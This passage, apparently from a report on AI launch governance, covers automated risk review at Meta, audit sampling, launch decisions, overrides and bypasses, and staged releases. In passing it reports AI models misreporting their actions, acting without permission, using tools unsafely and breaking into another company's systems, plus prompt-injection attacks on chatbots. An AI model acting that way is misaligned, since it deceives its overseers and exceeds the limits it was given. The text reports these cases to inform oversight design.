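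In March 2026, Meta described its use of AI in risk review in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, by Protti. The company had expanded its privacy review into a Risk Review programme that also covers safety and security, and it was conducting tens of thousands of reviews a year. Experts had often spent hours gathering information and completing standard forms before a review could begin. AI now fills in much of the paperwork, compares proposals with a library of policies and laws from around the world, and looks for problems while engineers are still writing the code. Protti's stated goal is a culture in which manual processes are used only as a fallback.

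Protti also writes that in most cases AI does a first pass and experts double-check it for accuracy. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because if an expert checks every first pass, every review still involves manual work. The audits described in The Week suggest that experts check only some, at least for low-risk updates, which would mean that most launches go out without anyone outside the product team having looked at them.

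Meta now conducts an average of 1,800 reviews a month across the whole programme, compared with the 1,400 it conducted for privacy alone. If it automated 90 per cent of them, people would conduct about 180 a month. The system contains hundreds of reusable requirements, such as a deadline for deleting data when a user asks, and Meta continuously checks that its technical solutions meet them. If no requirement covers a new product, as happens with some AI features, senior specialists make the important decisions, and Meta turns these into requirements for later launches.

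Meta has a separate plan for AI to take over 90 per cent of content review, which covers what users post. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI already does half of that work. The two plans are easy to confuse because both involve the figure of 90 per cent.

### Consistency, speed, novelty and incentives

Meta's best argument for automating routine reviews is probably consistency. Two reviewers may treat the same feature differently, and one reviewer may be stricter on some days than on others. A deadline for deleting data should not depend on who reviews it. But this argument supports fixed rules much more than language models, whose answers can vary. Consistency also means that one mistake affects every similar launch. Automated mistakes have spread widely in Meta's customer support, where attackers got an AI chatbot to change the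 email addresses on Instagram accounts, affecting about 34,000 users, according to Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026).

The case for speed is also strong, especially when software finds a problem during development, before other features depend on the faulty part. Whether faster reviews also make products safer depends on how the company uses the time it saves. Suppose the invented company automates 90 per cent of its 30,000 light reviews. This would free 90 reviewers, and reassigning 12 of them would double the time for every deep review. If the company dismissed all 90, its experts would have no more time for difficult cases than before.

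EPIC's claim that AI can't identify new risks is too strong. Google already uses a language model to generate new attacks on its browser agent, and a model trained on a wide range of text may identify harms outside a reviewer's field. The claim is more accurate for fixed rules and for systems trained to predict past approvals. Meta's chatbot standards once permitted romantic conversation with children, and several departments had approved them. Software trained on those approvals would have treated the conversations as acceptable.

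Meta addresses this by sending novel cases to people, but the system must first identify them as novel. Suppose the questionnaire asks whether a feature collects new kinds of data. The team behind the hypothetical chatbot could truthfully answer no, since users had always typed the same things into it. But the chatbot would now keep its own interpretations of what they typed and rely on them for months. A person or language model reading the proposal might have flagged this change, but a rule based only on the questionnaire answer would not.

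Incentives are the hardest problem for this kind of automation. As in triage, the team that wants the launch describes its own product, but here it also decides whether to ask for human advice and confirms that it has met the requirements. Because decisions are instant, the team can also try different answers until it gets approval, unless the company records every attempt. Automation does remove one source of pressure, because no reviewer has to worry that an angry vice-president will damage their career. But the vice-president may still be able to get a rule changed, so control of the rules matters as much as control of individual decisions did before.

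### Limits on automatic approval

A defensible system starts by limiting what software may approve. Meta has published a detailed example from a related field, code review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system that approves some code changes without a human reviewer and sends the rest to people. Meta built RADAR because AI tools had greatly increased the amount of code that employees had to check.

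For changes written by AI, RADAR applies several checks in turn, and a change must pass all of them:

- Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as code subject to US financial reporting law.
- A statistical model estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident, and only changes with low scores continue.
- A language model reads the code. It must classify every part as a safe kind of change, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

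Meta sets further conditions for the automated routines that write many of these changes. A routine must have gone 60 days without causing an incident, and engineers must have reversed or rejected few of its changes. Meta limits how many of each routine's changes RADAR can approve in a day, and it waits before applying them so that a person can object. It can also pause automation for any use that causes a safety incident.

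RADAR, Meta's automated reviewer, has reviewed over 535,000 changes and put about 331,000 into use. Changes that went through RADAR caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reversed them at a third of the rate. But Meta selects low-risk changes for RADAR, and these would cause fewer incidents even if RADAR approved everything it received. Sending a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers would give a fairer comparison.

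Product reviews also provide slower feedback than code reviews. Faulty code often causes a visible failure within hours, and engineers can roll the code back. A companion chatbot that makes lonely teenagers lonelier may run for months before anyone notices, so 60 days without an incident would prove little.

Still, a company could apply the same approach to launches. Software could send any launch to a human reviewer but approve only those that meet narrow conditions. Fixed rules would exclude from automatic approval anything with a new model, access for children, health advice, persistent memory or the ability to act for a user. A language model could add concerns to a file but could not remove a requirement imposed by a fixed rule. This would limit the damage if a product team found wording that made the model more lenient. Such exclusions cost money because people must do more of the reviews.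 In the invented company, sending another 3,000 light reviews to people would take ten more reviewers.

### Auditing automated decisions

Even with strict limits, some automated decisions will be wrong, and the company needs to estimate how many. Suppose software decides 27,000 of the invented company's 30,000 light reviews each year. Auditors pick 300 of those decisions at random, redo the reviews from the beginning and find no errors. By the rule of three, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, or about 270 wrong decisions a year. If only 27 were wrong, a sample of 300 would miss all of them about three-quarters of the time.

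A larger sample gives a stronger guarantee. If a sample of 3,000 decisions had no errors, at most about 25 of the 27,000 would plausibly be wrong. At five hours each, reviewing 300 decisions takes one person a year, and reviewing 3,000 takes ten people a year. Either sample would leave the company most of the savings from automation, since having people make all the decisions would take 90 reviewers.

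A random audit, like a representative set of product tests, can include too few cases from a small group. Suppose 1,000 of the 27,000 decisions concern features for teenagers. A random sample of 300 would include about 11 of these. Even if auditors found no errors in those 11, the group's error rate could plausibly be nearly 24 per cent, or almost 240 wrong decisions. If they instead sampled 300 decisions from this group alone and found no errors, fewer than ten of the 1,000 would plausibly be wrong. The company therefore needs random samples to estimate the overall error rate and targeted samples for launches that could do the most harm. Other good targets are launches where the team changed its answers after a refusal, or where the language model and the fixed rules gave different results.

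These calculations assume that auditors recognise every wrong decision they review. If they recognise only half, 540 errors could remain even when they find none in a sample of 300. People tend to agree with an answer they have already seen, so auditors should reach their own decision before they see the software's. They also need more than the questionnaire, because an auditor who reads the same inaccurate answers as the software will usually reach the same decision. Trying the product takes longer but can reveal that a product described as a spelling assistant also offers advice on depression.

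When an audit finds one error, the company should look for others. If a faulty rule approved a launch, it probably approved similar ones too, and the company can look up every launch to which the rule applied. Many of those products will already have users, so an audit after approval limits harm but doesn't prevent it. For more serious categories, the company could audit a sample of launches before release and accept a delay of a few days for those launches.

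### A named owner and a way back

Each rule needs a named owner outside the product teams who understands why the rule exists and has the authority to change it. The launch record should include the owner's name and the version of the rule that produced the decision. Sherman's assurance that people control the process would be easier to check if Meta named a person responsible for every instant decision. The company also has to limit how many rules each person owns, because an owner with 400 rules and no time to read audit results would be responsible in name only.

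Rules should also expire. When Meta turns a specialist's decision on a new product into a requirement, a judgement made with little evidence can apply to hundreds of later launches. A company could have each rule's owner review it after a year, or sooner if monitoring reveals a harm the specialist did not expect.

The company must also be able to withdraw the automation. It can decide in advance what would trigger this, such as one wrong approval that exposed children to sexual content. The software would then stop applying the faulty rule, and people would review new launches and recheck those the rule had already approved. If the rule covered 3,000 launches a year, the new launches alone would need ten reviewers. A company that had dismissed its reviewers would have to halt those launches or keep using the faulty rule, and managers would be tempted to keep using it if a product event was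 approaching.

Keeping some routine reviews manual helps preserve a company's capacity for human review. New reviewers learn from simple cases what an ordinary launch looks like, and they need that knowledge to recognise an unusual one. If software handles every simple case for several years, few of the company's reviewers may be able to do the work, even if it still employs enough of them.

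## Making the launch decision

When software can't clear a launch, people decide using the evidence available. By then, the product team has usually planned around a date, and the tests have left some questions unanswered. A good procedure sets out in advance which decisions reviewers can choose from and who takes responsibility for the result.

### The file and the four decisions

Reviewers work from a file. For the invented chatbot that remembers its users, the file would list the exact version due for release, each criterion with its test result, and anything nobody tested, such as how the chatbot's notes behave over several weeks. The product team argues for the launch in one part of the file, and the reviewers write their recommendation in another, which the team can answer but not edit. If two specialists disagree, the file should include both opinions, because a compromise such as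 "moderate risk" would hide that the child psychologist wanted to stop the launch.

The reviewers then choose one of four outcomes:

| Decision | Example for the memory feature | What the reviewers write down |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Launch to adults in the tested languages | The version, users and countries the approval covers |
| Approve with conditions | Launch once the chatbot asks before it stores a diagnosis | A check for each condition, and who runs it |
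| Delay | Wait for a test that simulates two months of conversation | The missing evidence, who will produce it and by when |
| Refuse | Do not build a memory of users' suspicions about other people | The reasons, so that the next team with the same idea can find them |

When a company delays a launch without setting a date to reconsider it, the delay can become a refusal that nobody has to defend. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which cites the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI indefinitely halted work on an "adult mode" for sexually explicit conversation because it wanted long-term research on how intimate chats with AI affect users. That is a good reason to wait, but a halted feature can also come back quietly when managers change. Setting a date to reconsider it, even a year away, would make that less likely.

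Approval with conditions appeals to both the team and the reviewers, because the team keeps its date and the reviewers get some of what they wanted. It fails easily if the conditions are vague. A tester can check that "a deleted note never affects a later conversation", but not that a team will "monitor closely". Someone other than the engineer who did the work should test each condition on the version due for release, and the launch should stay blocked until the result is on file. If a launch has eight conditions and engineers' own reports of completion are right 95 per cent of the time, about one such launch in three would go out with at least one condition unmet (1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34 per cent).

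### Accepting the remaining risk

The person who accepts the residual risk needs the authority to stop the product and should answer for the outcome. Reviewers who had to sign would have a reason to keep asking for one more test, while product managers would be inclined to sign too quickly. This suggests that someone senior to both should sign, such as the vice-president in the invented company.

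The written acceptance should include a rough estimate of the harm, because "some privacy risk on shared devices" commits the vice-president to very little. The chatbot has 100 million weekly users. If 4 per cent share a device, a tenth of those have a stored health note, and each note has a 1 per cent chance per week of being shown to the wrong person, the chatbot will reveal about 4,000 illnesses a week. All three percentages are guesses, and the file should say so, but the estimate tells the vice-president what they are accepting, and monitoring can later correct the guesses. The executive should also see the number because the people whose illnesses are revealed have not agreed to the risk.

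Product teams need a way to appeal, since reviewers also make mistakes. Reviewers need one too, for when a manager approves a launch over their objection. The launch has to wait until the appeal is decided, and each side should see any new evidence from the other before the decision.

An *override* is a decision by senior managers to launch against the reviewers' advice. Some overrides are healthy. If a company has none in 450 reviews, its reviewers may be very persuasive, or they may object only when they expect to win. But if managers overrode half of all refusals, every team would appeal.

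### Advice or a veto

Microsoft's launch of Bing Chat in February 2023 illustrates the weakness of review that is only advisory. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model, had warned of "inaccurate or bizarre" responses. Microsoft released the chatbot anyway, and the chatbot told the site's staff that it wanted to be human. OpenAI could have delayed the launch if it had held a veto, but it is less clear that it should have, since the chatbot's behaviour later improved a great deal.

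Reviewers with a veto can object without needing unusual courage each time, but they aren't held accountable for the benefits lost when they block a launch. Executives who can't overrule the reviewers may also start appointing people who rarely object, which outsiders would find much harder to notice than an override.

A veto that a named executive can overrule in writing is probably better for most products. The reviewers' refusal then stops the launch by default, and the executive has to take responsibility for overruling it. Allowing no override makes sense for the few outcomes that a company bans outright, such as sexual images of children.

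A company can also let a test block a release. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". The model must pass this evaluation of its alignment, meaning how well it keeps to what people want from it, before the company's own staff can use it. A test can't be pressured as a human reviewer can, although a manager may still be able to lower the pass mark.

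### Fixed and open deadlines

Reviewers with no deadline can block a product by never answering. A fixed deadline prevents this and lets the product team plan, but it can cut testing short. OpenAI squeezed the testing of GPT-4o into a single week in 2024, according to The Washington Post's sources as cited by Futurism, and employees protested. In the Post's article, which the Sun Journal carried, an OpenAI representative replied that the team responsible had the full support of top executives. A year later, Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had cut the time for safety tests from months to days.

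A shorter review does not always produce less evidence, because software can run a huge number of prompts overnight. According to AiNews, OpenAI was expanding its automated evaluations because it updated its models more often. But finding out how teenagers feel after eight weeks with a companion chatbot takes at least eight weeks, so a ten-day review cannot provide that evidence, even if the launch decision depends on it.

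A company can set a deadline for the reviewers' decision without limiting the time for gathering evidence. Reviewers might have ten working days to answer once the file is complete. If they miss the deadline, the case should go to their superior. It should not pass automatically, because the busiest reviewers would then approve the most launches without reading them. When the launch date can't move, the team can prepare a smaller product in advance. The hypothetical company could present its chatbot at the annual event with a memory for hobbies only, and add memory for health later.

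### What a delay costs

Delay can also harm people, if the product would have helped them. A delay for further testing is worthwhile when

*q* × *d* × *H* > *w* × *B*

Here *q* is the probability that the product has a serious fault, *d* is the probability that the extra testing finds it, *H* is the harm the fault would do before the company corrected it, *w* is the number of weeks of delay, and *B* is the benefit users lose each week.

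A hypothetical health assistant would lead 2,000 people a week to get treatment sooner, so delaying its launch by four weeks for testing would deprive 8,000 people of that benefit. There is a 10 per cent chance that it has a fault that would give 50,000 people dangerous advice, and the tests would find such a fault 60 per cent of the time. The delay would therefore prevent 3,000 cases of dangerous advice on average. If only the number of people matters, the company should launch without delay. But if following the advice is on average three times as bad as getting treatment late, the delay prevents the equivalent of 9,000 late treatments and is narrowly worthwhile. The decision depends on a judgement about severity that the company cannot get from tests. It also depends on *B*, which is small for a feature that saves people a little typing.

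Companies that favour early release argue that it reduces *H* because they learn quickly from real use. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft said in 2023. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* criticises his remark as a case for testing on the public. OpenAI calls its approach "iterative deployment". According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, praised most of the post in which the company explained this approach but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2. OpenAI had at first withheld the full version of that model in 2019. People who remember that caution as needless will demand stronger evidence before they accept another delay.

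Mehdi's argument is good for faults that users notice and the company can undo, such as a chatbot's odd remarks. It is much weaker for harm that goes unnoticed, as when someone trusts a wrong answer and doesn't see a doctor.

Competition gives a company more to lose by delaying a launch. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work on its models over safety concerns, days after its rival Anthropic had insisted that it didn't need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Under a clause in OpenAI's rules quoted by AiNews, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

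Delaying a launch does less harm to users when another company already offers a similar product, because they lose only the difference between the two while they wait. An executive who argues that a launch is urgent because a rival has just released the same thing is describing harm to the company, but also giving a reason to think that users can wait.

### Meta's AI characters for minors

Some of Meta's safety staff objected to the plans for its AI characters, chatbots with invented personalities that the company released in early 2024. The objections became public on 26 January 2026, when filings in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta over the safety of children on Facebook and Instagram disclosed internal emails and messages. DZRH News republished the Reuters account of them. Mark Zuckerberg wrote none of the documents cited in the filing, so his position appears only in what other people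 wrote.

| Question | What the internal documents contain |
|---|---|
| Could adults have romantic chats with characters under 18? | Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that such a product was not "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, head of global safety, agreed. In February an employee relayed that Zuckerberg also wanted these chats blocked. |
| Could minors have sexual chats? | The same employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted "explicit" ones blocked for at least younger teenagers. In March two employees discussed romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18. |
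| How strict should the rules be in general? | The summary of a meeting on 20 February attributes to Zuckerberg the view that Meta should be "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have racier conversations. |
| Would parents get a way to switch the chatbots off? | An employee wrote in March that staff had "pushed hard" for this, and that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg. |

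The state also alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and declined to impose reasonable limits that would have protected children from sexually exploitative conversations. Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents. He said even those documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create underage romantic characters.

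Stone has a point about the first question in the table, where the position attributed to Zuckerberg matches that of the safety staff, but his reply doesn't cover older teenagers or romantic chats that stop short of being explicit. On parental controls, the documents suggest an override, but the evidence is third-hand, because one employee wrote down what managers had said about someone else's decision. Zuckerberg may have had a respectable reason, such as protecting teenagers' privacy from their parents. A signed decision with a one-sentence explanation would have shown whether he made it and why.

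Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, also thought the approach unwise. He worried that teenagers could come to use the companions mainly for sexual interactions.

Meta changed course over the following two years. After the 2025 controversy over its written chatbot standards, it previewed controls that would let parents block particular characters or switch off one-to-one chats with them. Days before the filings became public, it suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until a new version was ready. Communicate's *Meta halts AI chatbot interactions for teens amid child safety scrutiny* reports that Meta would identify teenagers by the birthdates they gave and by software that estimates age. The new characters would have parental controls and keep to topics such as education, sports and hobbies. Teenagers could still use Meta's general AI assistant.

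Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* points out that Meta was now building the controls Zuckerberg had allegedly rejected. Nearly two years had passed since the employees' exchange about them. Staff could have required these controls as a condition of launch, but the lack of them had become a reason to withdraw the product from a whole age group.

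The trial began on 9 February and lasted nearly seven weeks. According to WTOP (2026), the jury decided that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its platforms, violating New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. The Journal's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* reports that jurors found thousands of violations and set a penalty of $375 million. Meta said it disagreed and would appeal. A judge was to hear the state's remaining claim separately, starting on 4 May. JURIST's *US state court fines Meta for violating New Mexico consumer protection law* (2026) lists effective age verification among the measures sought.

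The verdict covers Meta's social media platforms and what the company told the public about them. It doesn't establish who made which decisions about the AI characters, so it doesn't confirm the state's account of Zuckerberg's role in their launch.

### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

In the Meta case, the documents at least show that people argued before the launch. A product can also reach users before the reviewers have seen it, which is called a *bypass*.

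Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful new models. In an account for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Microsoft explains that the two companies defined capability levels that trigger a review before a model is first released or used in a product. Their teams gave the board detailed documents on how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks. Microsoft then ran a second review of the product that contained the model. Microsoft lists GPT-4 among the models the board had reviewed.

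In June 2024, Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Kokotajlo said that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4, and that he had heard the board had not approved the test. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

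In the NZ Herald's version of the article, Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw denied that the tests had used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. In the updated version, which JL (2024) reposted, he said that "after more research" Microsoft had found that Bing ran "a small flight" that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. A flight is a trial on a limited group of users. Shaw added that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later. He thus confirmed the bypass, but as quoted he didn't address Kokotajlo's claim that the board stood by afterwards.

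Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about the test in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, Campbell did not think the model had posed a huge risk. She worried about the precedent, because the company needed safety processes that it knew people were following reliably before the technology became more powerful. Her concern seems right, because a team that skips a review without consequences learns that it may be able to skip the next one too, even if the product was harmless.

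OpenAI's board of directors knew less than it should have. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which draws on a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman, the chief executive, did not tell the directors about the test in India. He also told them that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the safety board had approved only one. TechCrunch lists the India test among the warning signs that led the directors to briefly dismiss Altman in 2023.

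Musk's lawyer made a similar allegation about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, contending that Altman released it without a safety review and falsely told others it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that David Schizer, an expert witness paid by Musk's side, said a board could not accept such conduct. Schizer was asked to assume the facts were true, so his testimony is not evidence that they were. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) records that the jury sided with OpenAI. However, the case was about the company's change from a charity to a business, not whether it had followed its launch procedures.

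Two details of the India test are useful to anyone designing such a procedure. Microsoft's spokesman first gave a wrong answer about which model the users had received, which suggests that the company had no quick way to look it up. Because the safety board approved the test later, a list of each model's current status would have shown the model as approved, and only the dates would have shown that users received it before the approval.

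### OpenAI stops GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model was to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming assistant, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (CNA, 2026), a Reuters report. OpenAI cancelled the release in late September. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

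Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why the company cancelled the release of a new model in an interview for *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor with users about which actions it had taken. It was also worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. OpenAI planned to work on the safety of more capable successors rather than repair this model and release it later.

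After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. In its account of preparing to release Astra, OpenAI sets a very high standard of alignment for models with advanced hacking skills. It also requires safeguards that can quickly detect and contain unauthorised actions as a second layer of defence.

This launch was probably easier to stop than the flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025, for several reasons. The researchers had test results they could compare with the previous model's, whereas the testers in April had only an impression that something was off. Everyone understands the criterion "worse than what users have now", although a company that relied on it alone could keep releasing equally bad models. Stopping also did users little harm, since they kept the older model. OpenAI released GPT-6.2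 Astra in November, about a month after the cancelled model's planned release date. That month, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company said its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

The company may also have benefited from the announcement, since publicly refusing a launch is good evidence of caution when a business is preparing to sell shares. That doesn't make the decision wrong, but companies have more reason to publicise the launches they stop than the ones they approve over objections, so outsiders will hear about a biased selection. To judge how strict OpenAI's launch review is, they would need to know what scores the model got, what scores it needed, and how many other models came close.

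### What belongs in the record

Overrides and bypasses leave different traces, and a company can find most of them by comparing a few fields in its own records:

| What the records contain | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| The reviewers recommended refusal, and an executive approved the launch with a signed reason | An open override |
| The recommendation changed from "refuse" to "approve" after a meeting, with no new evidence | An override that the reviewers had to put their names to |
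| The first user received the product before the date of the decision | A bypass, even if approval came later |
| Users received a different version from the one in the file | A bypass through a late change |
| The engineer who had to meet a condition also marked it as met | A condition that nobody verified |

The case in the second row is the hardest to detect because the final document looks like an ordinary approval, so the company has to keep earlier drafts and let dissenting reviewers record their objections in their own words. For the third and fourth rows, the time of first use and the version number should come from the software that delivers the product, since a team that skipped a review is unlikely to report it on a form. Nobody should be able to overwrite an entry, and a later approval should appear as a new line with its own date.

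Besides these fields, a record needs the decision-maker's name, the evidence they saw, their reason for the decision, a concrete description of the residual risk, and the date their acceptance of that risk expires. For most launches, this fits on two pages.

A two-page signed record of the decision would have helped any Meta executive who had weighed the risk carefully. New Mexico obtained the company's internal messages without any such record, and those messages contain the objections but very little of the reasoning on the other side. Lawyers may still reasonably object that a record gives opponents in court a signed admission that the company knew of a risk, and some companies will respond by writing down less.

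## Releasing in stages and monitoring use

When an executive approves a product for launch, the company has test results and estimates but little idea of what millions of people will do with it. A staged release limits how many of them an undiscovered fault can reach, and the company can use monitoring to judge whether it is safe to add more. Staging does little good without monitoring, because a company that never reads the complaints from one stage will carry the same faults into the next and only delay the harm.

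### From employees to everyone

Employees usually get a new product first. They can describe a fault precisely, and the company can reach all of them if it has to withdraw the feature. Microsoft tried GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, on a few of its own teams and extended it to others once early use had revealed no significant risks. But employees are poor substitutes for the public, because none of them are young teenagers and few will tell their employer's chatbot about a suicidal thought. Invited testers come from a wider range of backgrounds, but people who volunteer for a preview tend to be enthusiasts who forgive odd behaviour.

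The company can then limit the release by age, country or language. In May 2026, after the tests with clinicians and members of the public, Microsoft opened Copilot Health to selected adults in the United States. It planned to gather their feedback systematically and improve the product before offering it more widely. These limits exclude whole categories of risk. An age limit, for example, prevents a child from asking the product about a dose, provided the company can tell who is a child.

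Google expands its models and products around the world in phases to leave time for safety work on different languages and regions. It also has stricter protections for users under 18. A sensible condition for adding a language is that someone on staff can read complaints in it. Users in the first country take the first risks. If a company starts where regulators are weak and few journalists are watching, as it may be tempted to do, it will hear about its mistakes later.

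In a *percentage rollout*, software gives the feature to a random share of users, so the company can compare them with similar people who don't have it. Suppose the invented chatbot, with its 100 million weekly users, normally draws 20 complaints a week per million users, and a new feature raises this by a quarter. At one per cent of users, the company would expect 25 complaints a week instead of 20, but chance alone produces 25 or more in about one week in six. At ten per cent, it would expect 250 instead of 200, and chance alone would produce that many in fewer than one week in a thousand. The one per cent stage can therefore reveal a severe problem but will often miss a moderate one.

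Microsoft released its assistant Copilot Cowork through its early-access programme, Frontier, in late March 2026 and to customers generally in June. In between, the team collected feedback, looked for problems in real use and checked that the safeguards worked. Cowork asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user gave permission in the original instructions. A company could count how often users refuse these requests. Frequent refusals would suggest the assistant misunderstands people, while almost none might mean people approve its actions without reading them. Microsoft does not say how many people used the preview or what result would have delayed the June release.

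A company should write down such conditions before each stage begins, when nobody has a result to defend. The invented company restarted its memory feature at one per cent of users. It might require eight weeks at that level, because the first fault appeared in the seventh week. It might also require a confirmed rate of unapproved health notes below the limit of 1 in 1,000, and proof that the complaint form works, since a lack of complaints could otherwise mean that the form is broken.

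It should be easier to pause a release than to expand it. Software can switch the feature off when a measured rate passes its limit, and any engineer on duty can do the same, but only the reviewing body can switch it back on. If a pause turns out to be unnecessary, people have usually lost a few days of a feature they managed without before.

Companies also have to measure harm during a staged release. Users who tried the flattering ChatGPT update in 2025 liked it, so their approval alone would have been a reason to release it to everyone.

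### What a small preview can miss

Suppose a chatbot causes a serious harm once in 100,000 conversations, and its preview consists of 50,000 conversations. The chance that the preview contains no such harm is (1 − 1/100,000)^50,000, or about 61 per cent. If the company saw no harm and released the chatbot, it would cause about 5,000 cases in its first 500 million conversations.

The preview would need about 300,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of at least one case, by the rule of three. Large companies can reach that number easily. One per cent of the invented chatbot's users is a million people, and if each has five conversations a week, about 50 cases will occur in the first week.

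But somebody must also notice these cases. If one affected person in a hundred complains, the 50 cases will produce half a complaint on average, and the chance of receiving none is again about 61 per cent. If the company relies only on complaints, it has gained nothing by enlarging the preview a hundredfold.

The length of a stage matters as well as its size. At five conversations per user per week, a million users produce five million conversations in one week, and 100,000 users produce four million in eight weeks. The one-week stage is slightly better for finding a rare fault that appears immediately. But only the eight-week stage could reveal the invented chatbot's tendency to build on a user's suspicions, because that took weeks to do damage.

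### Six sources of information

Google describes its monitoring after launch as a mixture of automated systems and human review. It studies logs to learn how people use its products, asks users for feedback, and follows social media and reports from trusted partners. Microsoft uses similar methods and also investigates reports from security researchers. Each source needs an owner and a rule for when to act, or staff will collect information that nobody uses. The invented company might divide the work like this:

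| Source | Owner | How often someone reads it | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Engineers who run the product | Software checks constantly; an engineer looks daily | Missing entries, or an error rate twice the previous version's |
| Automated detectors | Safety team outside the product team | Daily | A confirmed rate above the release criterion |
| Conversations read by people | Trained reviewers | Daily, up to a fixed number | One confirmed case of a banned output, or three similar surprises |
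| User reports | Support staff | Within an hour if someone may be in danger, otherwise daily | Any credible injury, or five similar complaints in a week |
| Outside researchers | Security response team | Every working day | A fault that staff can reproduce |
| Press and social media | Communications staff, with a safety specialist | Several times a day | A specific allegation of serious harm |

Logs record what the software did, such as which version answered and which tools it used. They are useful for counting and reconstructing events, but they rarely show whether anyone was hurt. Over the past year, Microsoft has added logging requirements for AI to its rules for secure software. It has also built a system that searches the logs of Microsoft 365 Copilot, its workplace assistant, for hidden instructions, manipulated memory and attacks spread over several messages. The system searches logs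 both as events happen and afterwards, so investigators can look for a newly discovered attack in old records.

People who read conversations can recognise a problem that nobody has defined yet. But they are unlikely to find rare harms by reading at random. If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will contain none about 90 per cent of the time. Reviewers should therefore spend most of their time on conversations that a detector flagged or a user reported, and also read a small random sample to look for unexpected problems.

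User reports can include information that logs don't, such as whether someone took the wrong dose after the conversation ended. They are much less useful for finding harms that people don't recognise, because a teenager who enjoys a chatbot's company is unlikely to complain that it is displacing friends.

Journalists often hear from people who never contacted the company. Meta removed its rules on romantic roleplay with children only after Reuters asked about them. Lawsuits also produce evidence, but usually long after the harm. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* reports that a California court has combined several cases involving ChatGPT and users' mental health into one proceeding.

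Somebody also has to read the sources together, because three odd complaints, a slight rise in a detector's count and a post on a parents' forum may each fall below its own threshold but result from the same fault. Teams whose products share a model should share findings too. Microsoft uses problems found on Foundry, its developer platform, to adjust safeguards in consumer applications such as Bing Image Creator, and vice versa.

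### What outside researchers reported to Microsoft

The Microsoft Security Response Center, which investigates reported faults, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025. More than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. The centre handles security for all of Microsoft's products, so the 11,000 may include reports unrelated to AI, and the figures don't show what share of AI reports became cases.

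Microsoft classified 28 per cent of the cases by impact as "not a vulnerability", 21.3 per cent as disclosure of information and 13 per cent as AI-derived harm. A further 7.4 per cent were not a safety harm, and staff couldn't reproduce 4.5 per cent. If the percentages refer to the 600 cases, Microsoft did not accept or could not confirm a fault in about 240 of them, and about 80 involved AI-derived harm. Microsoft warns that the data are noisy and the results "directional rather than precise".

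A high share of rejected cases results partly from letting people submit doubtful reports, and a company that discouraged them would also lose some good ones. The 28 per cent figure also depends on Microsoft's own definition of a vulnerability. A researcher who shows that a chatbot encourages an eating disorder may have found a serious problem that doesn't fit a list written for security flaws.

The subjects reflect who sends the reports. The most frequent were malicious use, weapons such as chemical and biological ones, and command injection, in which an attacker gets a system to run commands. Researchers also found more ways to hide instructions in audio, images and QR codes, and more problems in assistants that write code. Skilled people look for these things on purpose, so eighty cases of AI-derived harm in a year provide very little information about the people who ask Microsoft's consumer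 products about their health.

### The gap in Copilot's audit log

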